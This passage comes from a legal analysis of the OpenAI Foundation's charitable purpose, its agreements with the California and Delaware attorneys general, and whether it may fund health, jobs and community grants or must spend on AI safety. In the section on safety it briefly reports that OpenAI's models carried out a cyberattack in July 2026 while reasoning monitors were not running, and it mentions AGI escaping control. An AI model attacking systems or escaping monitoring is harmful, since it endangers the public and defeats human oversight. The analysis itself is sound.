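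The agreements contain no corresponding rule against the Foundation paying for things the company would otherwise have paid for. Not For Private Gain raised concerns about such spending in the case of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. The OpenAI Foundation became a founding partner in June 2026, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses.

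Paragraph 14 gives some protection against such conflicts by requiring a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, took that seat in September 2026, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a review of the agreement's first year by critics. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Christiano and Zico Kolter, can now consider a grant without also answering to the company's shareholders.

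### How Delaware's statement differs

Not For Private Gain compared the two documents clause by clause. Their terms are numbered differently but are nearly the same. However, the comparison lists no Delaware equivalent for the promise in paragraph 6.

| Term | California paragraph | Delaware paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's mission survives the restructuring | 3 | 2 |
| The company publishes the Charter | 4 | 3 |
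| The nonprofit's directors must further the mission | 5 | 4 |
| The nonprofit carries out its purpose under its certificate | 6 | None |
| Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions | 8 | 6 |
| The company supplies staff and technology | 13 | 11 |
| 21 days' notice of certain changes | 19 | 17 |

The comparison also, unsurprisingly, lists no Delaware equivalent for OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California. The absence of paragraph 6 probably matters little for Delaware, because Jennings supervises a corporation formed under her own state's law, which already requires the directors to follow the certificate. California was dealing with a corporation formed in another state, so it had more to gain from a written promise.

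### What the agreements leave out

Neither agreement divides the Foundation's money between causes, sets a minimum for AI safety spending, or requires the Foundation to spend a particular share of its assets. Neither defines the charitable purpose or explains what it would mean for AGI to benefit all of humanity.

The memorandum also omits the $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience, and OpenAI's May 2025 assurance to Bonta that nonprofit control would keep charitable funding "commensurate with the PBC's revenues and profits". Paragraph 25 excludes any understanding that the memorandum does not contain. If the Foundation halved the $25 billion or spent all of it on health, California could not sue under the memorandum for breach of the commitment. It would have to show that the Foundation had failed to carry out its purpose.

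Many of the clauses mention safety, but those clauses concern the company's models. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases these models, and it effectively has the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require precautions, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Kolter, the chair, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay.

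Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not the financial interests of shareholders. It does not restrict the Foundation's grants, because it applies to the company's board and the Foundation's board decides on grants. This is so even if the Foundation's safety budget counts as a safety issue "related to the OpenAI enterprise", on the ground that the enterprise includes the nonprofit. The rule also addresses a conflict that arises in the company, whose directors must otherwise balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The Foundation's directors already owe their duties to the mission. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover even the company's lobbying.

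Paragraph 12 of the memorandum comes closest to a general duty to do safety work. Under that paragraph, OpenAI will continue to take measures "to mitigate risks to teens and others" from AI and AGI. "OpenAI" in the memorandum means the nonprofit together with its subsidiaries, so safer ChatGPT settings for teenagers could help satisfy paragraph 12 without any grant from the Foundation.

No clause directly requires notice before the Foundation changes its own purpose. Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

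- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a material reduction in the rights of the Foundation's Class N shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The Delaware Department of Justice referred more broadly to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". According to Not For Private Gain's comparison, however, Delaware's clause covers the same changes except moving the headquarters.

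The requirement of identical missions partly closes this gap. If the Foundation replaced its AGI mission with one about health, paragraph 3 would require it to change the company's mission too, and that change requires notice. The board might try to avoid this by keeping the sentence about AGI and adding health as a second purpose, but it is unclear whether that would count as a change of mission.

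State and federal law require some disclosure of amendments, mostly after they are made. The Foundation would have to file an amendment with Delaware, but would not have to warn the attorney general first. Charities report significant changes to their governing documents on their federal tax returns, but only after the year has ended. It is less certain whether California law separately requires a Delaware charity to give advance notice. Paragraph 18 requires members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available to meet with Bonta's office twice a year, and the office could at least ask about planned changes then.

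### What the officials said about the purpose

Bonta and Jennings made their strongest statement about safety while they were still negotiating. On 5 September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, they wrote to OpenAI's board that OpenAI must ensure the safe deployment of AI, and that doing so "is mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission". WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* and MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) both quote this passage. Bonta and Jennings added that their offices would enforce this requirement.

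The letter goes further on safety than the certificate, which mentions it only after the words "may also". The letter is good evidence that both attorneys general considered safety part of the purpose, but they were writing about how the company releases its products. A charity could have a duty to make sure its own company's chatbot is safe without having a duty to pay for safety research elsewhere.

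Their statements at the end of October were broader. In her announcement, Jennings referred to OpenAI's "public safety mission", which was to have priority over the company's financial interests. She also spoke of the technology's potential to give underserved communities access to information and to speed up scientific and medical research, and said OpenAI had committed to use the technology and "this corporation's resources to benefit the public". In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had secured concessions ensuring that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose" and that safety would be prioritised. He listed the two separately, which suggests that he did not think safety was the whole charitable purpose.

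These remarks fit the AI-linked reading better than the other two. Jennings described medical advances as something AI could bring about, so her words support a grant for designing proteins with AI much more than one for a trial of an old vaccine. The phrase about the corporation's resources is broad enough to support the open reading, but she used it in a general summary of the deal. "Public safety mission" is also imprecise, since the purpose clause doesn't mention public safety.

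A judge deciding what the certificate means would give these statements little weight, and a Delaware judge might not look at them at all. Neither attorney general wrote the 2020 clause, and both were presenting the result of a negotiation to the public. Even an attorney general's considered opinion does not bind the courts, as *Holt* shows.

The statements would be more useful in a dispute about the wording of the agreements, because they show what the two offices were trying to obtain. They also give the Foundation's directors some idea of which decisions an attorney general is likely to challenge. On this evidence, an attorney general is much more likely to challenge an unsafe product than a medical grant.

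### Did the attorneys general approve the health grants?

Both offices had reason to know that OpenAI wanted its nonprofit to fund health. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would do charitable work in sectors such as health care, education and science. In May 2025, it told Bonta that the restructuring would support a future of "democratized AI with real impact in areas like health", along with education, public services and scientific discovery. The $25 billion plan became public on the day Jennings issued her statement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The agreements contain no objection to any of these plans.

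OpenAI could reasonably argue that this silence supports its reading. The attorneys general had strong bargaining power and negotiated detailed terms on board seats, the safety committee and, in California's case, the location of the offices. If they had thought medicine fell outside the charitable purpose, they could have demanded a clause excluding it.

But the offices agreed only not to oppose the restructuring, and they had almost no grants to judge, since the community and Alzheimer's grants came later. The plans OpenAI had described to Bonta were also for work that used AI. One project its lawyers cited would bring together more than 1,000 scientists to speed up discovery with AI. If the offices' silence did amount to approval, it would cover only health projects like that one, not all medicine.

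The attorneys general had also resisted OpenAI's original plan, under which the nonprofit would have done charitable work without controlling the company. Lawyers for the two states argued that the public mission had to survive the restructuring, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Their resistance suggests that they did not think a charity without that control would carry out the AGI purpose by itself. It is weaker evidence about whether a Foundation that still controls the company may make health grants, because the dispute was about control.

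In paragraph 28 of the memorandum, the attorney general also "expressly reserves all rights and waives none", a common way to settle one matter without giving up claims about others. Under paragraph 23, the memorandum does not determine either side's rights over "any other transaction or litigation", and a later grant would be another transaction. *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, reports that Delaware likewise made its decision depend on OpenAI meeting the conditions and kept the right to go to court.

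These reservations also leave older disputes unresolved. Because paragraph 23 preserves both sides' rights, California could still argue, for example, that the 2015 purpose governs the Foundation's shares, and the Foundation could still deny that any charitable trust exists.

A judge would probably find that paragraph 6 applies to the Foundation's later grants and that Bonta's decision not to object does not excuse them. The Foundation might cite paragraph 23 to argue that the memorandum has no bearing on those grants, but that would leave paragraph 6 with very little effect, because a charity carries out its purpose largely through what it does after signing such a document.

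Courts are also generally reluctant to let an official's past silence prevent a government from protecting the public. The silence still helps the Foundation in practice. An attorney general who challenged health grants as a whole would have to explain why the office had not objected to a $25 billion plan. The directors could also point to their openness about the plan as evidence that they acted in good faith.

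### The San Francisco court

Under paragraph 24, the Superior Court in San Francisco resolves disputes arising under the memorandum, and both sides consent to its jurisdiction. If Bonta claimed that a grant broke paragraph 6, the Foundation could not insist that only a Delaware court should hear the case.

Paragraph 24 specifies a court but not the governing law, and no other clause specifies one state's law for the whole memorandum. A San Francisco judge would have to interpret a Delaware certificate, probably by Delaware's rules, and follow *Holt* on any question governed by California law. This could favour the attorney general in a close case.

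The only parties to the memorandum are California's attorney general and the nonprofit. Many of the terms concern the company, so California would enforce them by requiring the nonprofit to use its control of the company. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. It sets no penalty for breaking its terms, so a judge who found that a programme fell outside the charitable purpose would have to choose a remedy, such as an order to stop the payments.

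Both attorneys general have since acted over a cyberattack that OpenAI's models carried out in July 2026, but they used other powers and did not challenge the grants. Delaware served an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

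## Does the purpose permit grants for health, jobs and communities?

The purpose in OpenAI's certificate probably permits grants for health, jobs and communities if AI is a real part of the work or the work responds to AI's effects. It probably doesn't permit grants unrelated to AI. Grants concerning jobs have the strongest support, because the certificate mentions economic initiatives. The case for medical grants depends on how broadly one reads the phrase about the technology's "associated benefits", and community grants vary too much for a single answer.

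The attorneys general did not settle this question, so the arguments come from scholars, campaigners and OpenAI. Most of the critics were writing about a plan that OpenAI later dropped, so their criticism doesn't always apply to the Foundation's current grants.

### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation run its operations in place of its nonprofit. The nonprofit would receive shares in the corporation at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would then hire its own staff and pursue "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". OpenAI said the plan would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history.

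Critics objected both to the nonprofit's loss of control and to the new causes it would fund. The two objections are easy to confuse because the nonprofit would have given up control to pay for those causes.

The objection about control was the stronger one. In a 2025 open letter signed by law professor Lawrence Lessig and Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Joseph Stiglitz, among others, Not for Private Gain argued that no price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control. The group accepted that a rich foundation could in principle buy some influence over how others build and govern AGI, but thought it could no longer buy as much as the nonprofit already had. This objection would have applied even if the nonprofit had promised to spend every dollar on AI safety.

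The signatories objected that work on these causes would not advance OpenAI's specific purpose. They pointed out that OpenAI did not even claim it would use the proceeds to ensure that safe AGI benefits everyone.

Taken literally, that objection would also count against a nonprofit that kept control and funded hospitals. The signatories did not take it that far. They said the nonprofit was already free to take up ambitious charitable work, and when they discussed OpenAI's plans for California, they set aside the question of whether those plans fitted the purpose. They also asked, without mentioning AI, that any profits above the investors' caps go "exclusively and directly to benefit humanity". Paying for malaria nets would satisfy that request. The letter therefore gives good support to the view that grants cannot replace control, but much less to the view that the nonprofit may not make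 health grants at all.

### How Not For Private Gain changed its view

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the nonprofit would no longer be confined to a charitable portfolio. In its follow-up letter that month, Not for Private Gain (2025) wrote that the new proposal "might be a step in the right direction", but asked OpenAI for more detail.

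Not For Private Gain became more positive after OpenAI completed its restructuring. In November 2025, the group called OpenAI's philanthropic plans "laudable" if OpenAI carried them out well. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) listed the Foundation's grant areas among signs of progress and described them as aligned with the directors' duties to the mission.

Both the 2024 plan and the later ones included health, so health cannot explain why the group's attitude changed. The addition of AI resilience explains part of the change. The group had described the original proposal as a separate nonprofit with no explicit link to AI safety or security, and in November 2025 it welcomed the greater focus on safety-related problems.

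The return of control to the nonprofit probably matters more. Under the 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have done little besides charitable initiatives, whereas under the final structure it can also pursue its purpose through OpenAI Group. Justice Kaus similarly distinguished in *Queen of Angels* between running clinics alongside a hospital and running them in place of one. But the clinics also had to fit the charity's articles, so control of OpenAI Group does not by itself make every health grant lawful.

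The word "aligned" is only modest legal evidence. It comes from a short passage about four broad programmes, and the group did not compare individual grants with the certificate. A grant can fall outside the purpose even if the programme it belongs to fits.

The group's membership also changed. Of the people who signed the April 2025 letter, only Tyler Whitmer and Nathan Calvin signed both the November 2025 statement and the September 2026 update. The law professors signed neither, but that doesn't show whether Lessig, for example, would now accept a grant to a hospital.

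### The scholars' arguments

Rose Chan Loui, the UCLA nonprofit specialist, addressed OpenAI's best defence of the 2024 plan in her 2025 article on nonprofit purpose. As she described it, the company claimed that only the nonprofit's activities would change, from working on AI to spending its share of the profits on other things, and that it would benefit humanity either way.

She thought this argument was plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but OpenAI's nonprofit had a specific one. Its primary activity was to oversee the company's development of AGI so that humanity would benefit. If it gave up that role to make grants, it would abandon its purpose, even if the grants did a lot of good.

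This reasoning is a serious problem for the open reading. If a grant qualified merely because the money came from AI and helped people, OpenAI's defence of the 2024 plan would have succeeded. In a late-2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, Chan Loui also described how charities usually treat the profits of a business they own. A nonprofit could run a spaghetti factory, pay tax on the profits, and use what remained for its charitable work. Owning the factory would not change that work, so a music school would still have to spend the profits on music.

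Unlike a music school's clause, OpenAI's mentions the benefits of the technology. But a supporter of the open reading would still have to show that those benefits include any money the technology earns.

Chan Loui's work is less helpful for choosing between the safety reading and the AI-linked reading. She told 80,000 Hours that a nonprofit without control would make grants "to whatever, presumably still in the scientific artificial intelligence research world", which suggests a fairly narrow view of suitable grants. But this was a passing prediction, and elsewhere in the interview she described the 2015 clause, about funding AI technology, as OpenAI's legal purpose, although OpenAI had replaced it more than four years earlier. Her 2025 article quotes the 2020 clause, including the words about associated benefits and educational and economic initiatives, but it focuses on control and doesn't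 examine what those words cover.

In their article on the proposed conversion, Chan Loui and Horwitz considered what the law would require if the nonprofit lost control of the company. The nonprofit would need fair payment and independence from OpenAI, and it would have to keep "the purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity". They evidently thought the purpose would still bind a nonprofit that had money but no company to oversee. Such a nonprofit could pursue the purpose through grants, but could not become a general medical charity.

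Aprill and colleagues warned that the for-profit business might subordinate the nonprofit's purpose to its own interest in profits. This risk is different from funding a cause outside that purpose. For example, a free course on using ChatGPT might fall within the purpose as education and still exist mainly to find customers for OpenAI. Aprill's later paper on the restructured Foundation covers its tax classification and the consequences, not the causes it supports.

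These scholars give good reasons to reject a grant whose only justification is that it helps people. But their published arguments do not rule out medical research that depends on AI, because the purpose they defend includes AI's benefits as well as its safety.

### OpenAI's case for spreading the benefits

OpenAI's lawyers made the opposing case in their May 2025 letter to California's attorney general. By then OpenAI had agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, so they could present work on health and education as an addition to the nonprofit's oversight of the company. They argued that AGI will not benefit all of humanity if only a few people can use it or gain from what it produces, so a programme that brings AI into hospitals, schools or public services advances the mission.

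Nearly all the examples in OpenAI's letter involve AI:

- Khan Academy, an education nonprofit, used OpenAI's technology to power a tutor for individual students.
- Be My Eyes used GPT-4 to help blind people and people with low vision.
- A group of 15 research institutions would share $50 million in research grants, computing and access to OpenAI's models.
- The California Journalism Project would build AI tools to help reporters find and analyse public information.
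- Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology, would develop a free online course in AI literacy.

The example with the loosest link to AI is the Hidden Genius Project, which trains young people of colour in leadership and entrepreneurship, but also in technology. The lawyers had good reason to claim as much freedom for the nonprofit as they could, but they gave no example as far from AI as a grant for malaria nets. Their letter therefore supports the AI-linked reading and provides almost no evidence for the open one.

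The letter's main weakness is that it treats the spread of OpenAI's products as nearly the same thing as the spread of AI's benefits. The lawyers counted free access to ChatGPT, which then had more than 500 million users, as part of carrying out the mission. Free access does distribute the technology, as the certificate permits. But if every new user counted as a charitable achievement, OpenAI could describe most of its marketing as charity.

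The Foundation has made similar arguments since it began giving on a large scale. In his March 2026 update, Taylor called the mission a "multi-faceted endeavor" and noted that AI was already changing how people work, learn and get medical care. *Come build the OpenAI Foundation* later said that fulfilling the promise of AGI would require "putting AI to work in new ways", including in medicine and civil society. The Foundation called one of its programmes "AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy".

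The Foundation's description of its health programme has also changed. An earlier page on OpenAI's website included a promise to accelerate health breakthroughs, without mentioning AI as the method. By mid-2026, the promise on the Foundation's own website was to use AI to accelerate breakthroughs.

The new wording fits the AI-linked reading better than the old wording did. Somebody may have chosen it on legal advice, or because it describes the programme more clearly. It can't make a grant permissible under the certificate, but a California judge might use it as evidence of how the Foundation understands its purpose, as Kaus used the hospital's statements to the tax authorities. It could also count against the Foundation, which would find it awkward to defend a medical grant that doesn't involve AI after telling the public that it uses AI to advance medicine.

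The certificate supports the jobs programme more directly, because it covers the study of AI's effects on society and "related educational, economic, and safety policy research and initiatives". A study of how AI changes wages fits that description almost exactly. A pilot of a public wealth fund also fits, if its aim is to learn how to share the gains from AI.

Direct help for workers is a slightly harder case because the word "policy" is ambiguous. If it applies only to safety, the clause covers any economic initiative related to AI. If it applies to all the items, the clause covers economic policy work but does not mention retraining schemes or payments to workers. The narrower reading would not necessarily exclude such help, because the clause introduces these items with "including", which suggests they are examples. A retraining scheme for people who lost work to AI could also count as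 spreading the technology's benefits. A scheme for people who lost their jobs when a mine ran out of coal would have little connection to the clause on either reading.

Medicine doesn't appear in the clause, so health grants depend on the argument that a treatment can be one of AI's associated benefits. That argument is sound when AI helps to find or test the treatment. The case for jobs grants is stronger than the case for health grants, but that order could reverse if the 2015 clause still governed the Foundation's shares.

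### What purpose would bind an independent charity?

Some critics wanted to move the money from OpenAI's nonprofit to a new charity. That charity would also need a purpose, so the same question would arise about which causes it could fund.

Public Citizen first answered this question very broadly. In December 2024, its *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise* asked the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and devote its assets, estimated at well over $30 billion, to "the charitable sector", which includes both food banks and cancer charities.

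Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, from September 2025, was more specific. It asked for new charities that "will advance the nonprofit's original mission", and described that mission in terms of research, safety and broad benefit. On that description, the new charities could have funded AI safety and probably the spread of AI's benefits too. If the attorneys general would not dissolve the nonprofit, Public Citizen asked instead that the $100 billion stake OpenAI was then proposing go to one or more independent charities. That request did not repeat the condition about the original mission.

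Public Citizen cared most about independence. It feared that a grantmaking nonprofit under OpenAI's influence would behave like a corporate foundation and promote the company's interests. An independent board would reduce that risk even if it funded the same causes.

Dissolving the nonprofit might also have made it easier to spend its money on causes other than AI, if OpenAI in 2020 kept the broad wording on leftover assets from its original certificate. The attorneys general could have prevented this by insisting that the new charities write the AGI mission into their founding documents, and a California court might have required a similar purpose anyway.

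EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, took the health conversions of the 1990s as a model. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the disputes over those conversions had established that a nonprofit's assets belong to the public and need independent governance. Under that model, OpenAI's successors would have kept working on AI, as the new foundations of the 1990s kept working on health.

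Nonprofit leaders quoted in the same article criticised the Foundation, but not for its choice of causes. Orson Aguilar, who heads LatinoProsperity and helps lead the coalition, asked whether the Foundation was more than "a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Catherine Bracy of TechEquity called it a glorified corporate social responsibility programme, whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion. Don Howard, the president of the James Irvine Foundation, said the first community grants were embarrassingly small. In these remarks, none of them objected to funding community groups, and Howard seems to have wanted the groups to receive more.

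PICO California, a network of faith and community groups that belongs to the coalition, accepted $450,000 from the Foundation for general support. PICO's director said this should be "only the beginning". PICO's position is consistent with a strict view of the purpose if the network's work helps people benefit from AI or protects them from AI's effects, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the Foundation may fund only AI safety.

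OpenAI's advisory commission offered one way to make that connection. According to Fortune (2026), it recommended that the nonprofit consult communities extensively about how AI affects them and use their answers to shape its grants. A tenants' group that challenges landlords' use of AI to screen applicants would fit that approach, but one that campaigns for better street lighting would not.

### Six grants under the three readings

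The table below applies the 2020 clause to six examples. This analysis is not a legal ruling, and it assumes that no director or company gains improperly from any of the grants.

| Grant | Safety reading | AI-linked reading | Open reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing of AI models | Permitted, because it helps to make AI safe | Permitted, because the certificate mentions safe development | Permitted |
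| AI-assisted Alzheimer's research | Not permitted, because it treats a disease and doesn't make AI safer | Permitted if AI contributes substantially to the research | Permitted |
| A public health dataset | Usually not permitted, unless its main use is to test medical AI for dangerous errors | Permitted if people will use it to train or test AI; doubtful otherwise | Permitted |
| AI literacy classes | Permitted if they teach people to recognise AI's risks; doubtful if they teach only job skills | Permitted, because they are education related to AI | Permitted |
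| Unrestricted support for a community group | Not permitted, unless the group works on AI safety | Doubtful, unless the group's own work has a clear link to AI | Permitted |
| Malaria nets | Not permitted | Not permitted, because AI supplies only the money | Permitted |

The table shows the main objections to the open and safety readings. The open reading excludes none of these grants, and the safety reading excludes work on AI's benefits that the clause expressly mentions.

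Under the AI-linked reading, a useful way to judge a grant is to imagine the project without AI. If little would change, its connection to AI is weak. A study that uses AI to design new proteins for Alzheimer's disease would need a different method without it. A conventional drug trial in which researchers used a chatbot to write their notes would be almost the same.

This test becomes more important as AI becomes an ordinary tool. Charities use computers for nearly everything, but that doesn't make a soup kitchen a computing charity. If any use of AI were enough, almost every grant would eventually qualify, and the AI-linked reading would permit nearly the same grants as the open reading. Under the stronger version of the test, a grant qualifies if it helps people gain something from AI that they would otherwise lack, or deals with something that AI has done to them.

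A grant can also be linked to AI by supporting its development, as the health datasets show. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the $25 billion commitment included "open-sourced and responsibly-built" health datasets to speed up diagnosis and treatment. Such a dataset may contain no AI, but it can make medical AI possible. Among the Foundation's actual grants, OpenADMET is a strong example because it will run competitions to test AI predictions about drugs. CTD Commons is a less certain example, because the files of abandoned drugs that it hopes to publish could help train AI models, but human chemists could also use them to learn from past failures. The Foundation would have a better case if it paid to put the files in a form that AI systems can process.

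AI literacy classes easily count as "educational". Even if "policy" applies to the whole phrase, the classes help to distribute the technology, because people who can't use AI will gain less from it. The greater risk is that the classes would benefit OpenAI. Not For Private Gain warned in its November 2025 statement that OpenAI might favour training people to use ChatGPT, since this would bring in business. A course that compares several companies' products and teaches students when to distrust all of them would be easier to defend.

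Whether the Foundation may fund malaria nets is less clear when the nets are part of an AI project. Suppose a charity used an AI system to predict outbreaks and decide which villages should receive nets first. The Foundation could pay for the system, and probably also for the nets needed to test whether it saves lives. Paying for every net the charity handed out over the next ten years would be harder to justify, because most of the money would be spent on nets.

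### The grants that are hardest to defend

The community grants of December 2025 have the weakest connection to the purpose. Recipients included churches, food banks and after-school programmes, and most had little or no connection to AI or technology, according to Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world’s richest charities. Now what?* (2026). Fortune reported that the grants' stated aims were to support AI literacy, strengthen civic life and create economic opportunity, and only the first of these mentions AI.

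Because the grants were unrestricted, the Foundation can't point to conditions that tie them to its purpose. PICO said its grant had no limits on advocacy beyond the ordinary rules for charities. The Foundation would have to defend the grants by explaining why it chose each group. In the forum post *The OpenAI Foundation has announced its first round of grants*, Larks (2025) doubted that the Foundation had used any real criteria. Some of the groups may have described good plans for AI in their applications. If so, the Foundation's files would be better evidence than its announcement.

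Vox noted that several recipients belonged to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring. A grant intended to quieten critics would serve the company, whatever the recipient did with the money. PICO's promise to remain active in the coalition suggests that its grant did not quieten it, and the Foundation may have chosen these groups for reasons unrelated to their criticism. A record of why it chose them would help to address the suspicion.

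Conventional trials of old medicines such as the shingles vaccine are almost as hard to defend. A successful trial could help many people, but so could malaria nets. The best argument would be that AI identified the treatment by analyzing patient records and the trial tests that prediction. The trial would then be the final step of an AI project, and even a negative result would help researchers improve the analysis. If doctors chose the vaccine from earlier studies and AI played no part, the Foundation would have to rely on something close to the open reading.

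The grant to Dollar For, which helps patients apply to have their hospital bills forgiven, raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The Foundation had said that this round of grants would support groups already doing "transformative AI work". If Dollar For uses AI to find eligible patients or complete their forms, the grant can extend that work to more people. The grant would still relieve poverty if volunteers did everything by hand, but it would have no obvious connection to AI.

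The directors could make doubtful grants much safer by recording their reasons before approving them. For the vaccine trial, the record should explain how AI contributed to the choice of treatment, what the trial will add, and who can use the data. For a community group, it should explain what the group plans to do about AI and why general support would help more than funding a particular project. The Foundation could also reserve part of each grant for AI training or for work on AI's local effects, and ask the group to report on that part.

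Such a record can show that AI mattered to a project and that the directors made an informed decision, which would help them under the business judgment rule. But it cannot bring a grant within the purpose if the connection does not exist. A judge would probably give little weight to an explanation written after a complaint, or to the same sentence about the promise of AI copied into many grant files.

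## Must the Foundation spend on AI safety?

The OpenAI Foundation probably has no duty to spend any particular share of its money on AI safety. But its directors have a duty to pursue safety somehow, because AGI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity. They can do this through grants and through their control of OpenAI Group PBC. A judge would let them choose the balance unless they neglected both or put the company's interests ahead of the charity's.

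### The argument for a duty

The certificate says only that the Foundation "may also" support safe development, so the argument that it must do so starts from the main phrase, where "ensure" refers to a result. If AGI helped terrorists start a pandemic, or escaped its developers' control, it would harm the people it was supposed to benefit. The California agreement requires the directors to act to further the mission, and *Oberly* describes a similar duty in Delaware law. On this argument, the directors can't treat preventing a catastrophe as one good cause among many, because cures and retraining schemes would do much less good after a catastrophe.

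OpenAI's statements support part of this argument. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* quotes David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who testified that OpenAI has emphasised safety as "a key part of its mission". Musk's lawyers paid Schizer as an expert witness, and he was discussing how OpenAI ran its business, not what grants it made. But both attorneys general had already told OpenAI that its charitable mission requires safe deployment.

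The case that safety belongs to the Foundation's main purpose is therefore strong. Anyone arguing that the Foundation has a duty to make safety grants would also have to show that it can't do enough by other means.

The best reason to think the Foundation must spend on AI safety is that OpenAI Group is only one of several companies trying to build AGI. *Not for Private Gain* points out that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, when the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity whether or not OpenAI builds it. The Foundation can make OpenAI Group delay a model, but it can't make Anthropic, Google or a Chinese laboratory do the same. It can influence their models mainly by paying for things that affect the whole industry, such as independent tests, safety standards and alignment research that any developer can use.

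Similarly, Zaremba, the Foundation's head of AI resilience, wrote that AI companies invest substantially in model safety, but that the problem also calls for independent institutions and public ways to check models. He was explaining a programme, not a legal duty, but directors who accepted his view and then funded none of this work would need to explain why.

The Foundation's directors would also find it hard to justify a long delay. *Not for Private Gain* reports that in August 2026 Altman predicted OpenAI would reach AGI, as he understands the term, by the end of that year, though only for use inside the company. If the other directors agree with him, they can hardly argue that grants for AGI safety can wait until the Foundation's shares are easier to sell.

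### The argument against a duty

The directors would first answer that the certificate sets a goal and lets them choose the means. Under the business judgment rule, a court would not ask whether they had chosen the best means. To order more spending on safety, a judge would have to decide that another million dollars for testing AI models would advance the mission more than another million for designing Alzheimer's drugs with AI. Judges avoid ranking good causes this way, and the certificate expressly allows the Foundation to support AI's benefits.

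The directors could also argue that they promote safety more effectively through the company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI Group from releasing a dangerous model, which no university with a research grant could do. The company also pays for safety work. In September 2026 it committed $1 billion to defending essential services in the United States against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). This was as much as the Foundation had planned to spend on all its programmes in a year. The company is offering AI tools, training and technical help, so the commitment may also bring it customers.

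OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes another project that the company runs without the Foundation. In November 2026 the company began letting assessors from four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

These examples help the directors only if the Foundation's control works in practice, and the evidence on that is mixed. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified that nobody had resisted its two formal requests for a delay. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not for Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff.

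The cyberattack that OpenAI's models carried out in July 2026 adds to the doubts. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by the company's AI agents to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The company later acknowledged that the monitors meant to read its models' reasoning did not run on the tests involved. Not for Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier failures.

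The outside assessments may also be weaker than they sound. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026) reports that Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive.

### Bret Taylor's testimony

Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company. In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, a lawyer asked him whether the Foundation had staff dedicated to AI safety research, and Taylor indicated that it did not. He described the company as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety", and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

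Not for Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript, agreed that the nonprofit is not designed to do safety research, but said that Taylor's description ignored OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general, under which the nonprofit oversees safety at the company. The group worried that OpenAI's leaders no longer saw this oversight as the nonprofit's job. In the 2025 *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor had described the nonprofit as "holding the authority that guides our future".

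Taylor was answering a narrow question about research staff, so his words may not fully describe how he sees the Foundation. Paul Christiano, the newest director, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has also joined the safety committee. In the Foundation's announcement of the appointment, Taylor said Christiano's experience would strengthen the board's oversight.

The testimony could still weaken the Foundation's position in a dispute over its safety budget. The best defence of a small budget is that the Foundation promotes safety by controlling the company. If the Foundation were only a grantmaker, it would have to pursue its whole purpose, including safety, through grants.

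### Three imagined budgets

Suppose the Foundation gives away $1 billion in a year, and its other grants all fit its purpose. Suppose also that "safety" means testing AI models, researching alignment, and doing other work to keep AI systems under human control.

If the Foundation spent 50%, or $500 million, on safety, nobody could plausibly accuse it of neglecting the subject. Someone might complain that it was neglecting AI's benefits, which the certificate also mentions, but a judge would leave that choice to the directors too. Their main difficulty would be finding enough good projects. If they approved weak projects without proper review to reach a spending target, they could breach their duty of care, as they could with careless grants for medicine.

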